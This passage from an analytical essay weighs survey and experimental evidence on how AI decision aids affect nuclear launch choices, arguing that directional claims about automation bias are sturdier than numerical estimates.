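These objections weaken numerical estimates the most. Burga's 31.4 percent launch rate depends on the participants, the figure the aid displayed and the options offered. Support varies even between surveys that use the same scenario. In the original 2017 version of the Iran survey, about 56 percent of Americans supported a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and save 20,000 troops. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, support for that strike rose with the number of troops at risk and reached only 50 percent at 40,000. None of these figures is a reliable estimate of the chance that a president would launch.

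Claims about direction are sturdier. In Burga's experiment, a trusted aid added about 23 points to the launch rate, while an aid that people had seen fail made no detectable difference. If both effects held for officers, and a share *q* of them had never seen their aid fail, the average effect would be

23*q* + 0 × (1 − *q*) = 23*q* points

The effect is positive for any *q* above zero, but it could be anywhere from almost zero to 23 points. Reluctance and extra checking could shrink it further without reversing it.

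The direction would change if enough people reacted the opposite way. The claim also applies only when AI advice is compared with no advice, not when it is compared with the same advice from a human analyst. Small changes to a scenario can reverse a result. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, women supported nuclear strikes more than men did in all ten surveys that gave a projected number of American deaths and described the strike as preventing all of them, but less than men did in the two that gave no number.

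A claim about how decision aids affect people is more credible when different kinds of evidence support it. Burga's experiment, the Patriot shootdowns and civilian research on LLM users all support the idea that people stop checking a system that keeps being right. Each has serious weaknesses, but not the same ones. The claim that people defer to an aid because it is a machine has much less support, since most studies that compared AI with human advice found little difference or a preference for the human.

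Shanahan warned that AI could shape what decision-makers believe without their knowing it, and the ship incident seems to be an example. Experiments that label their advice as AI-generated would miss this, however realistic they were.
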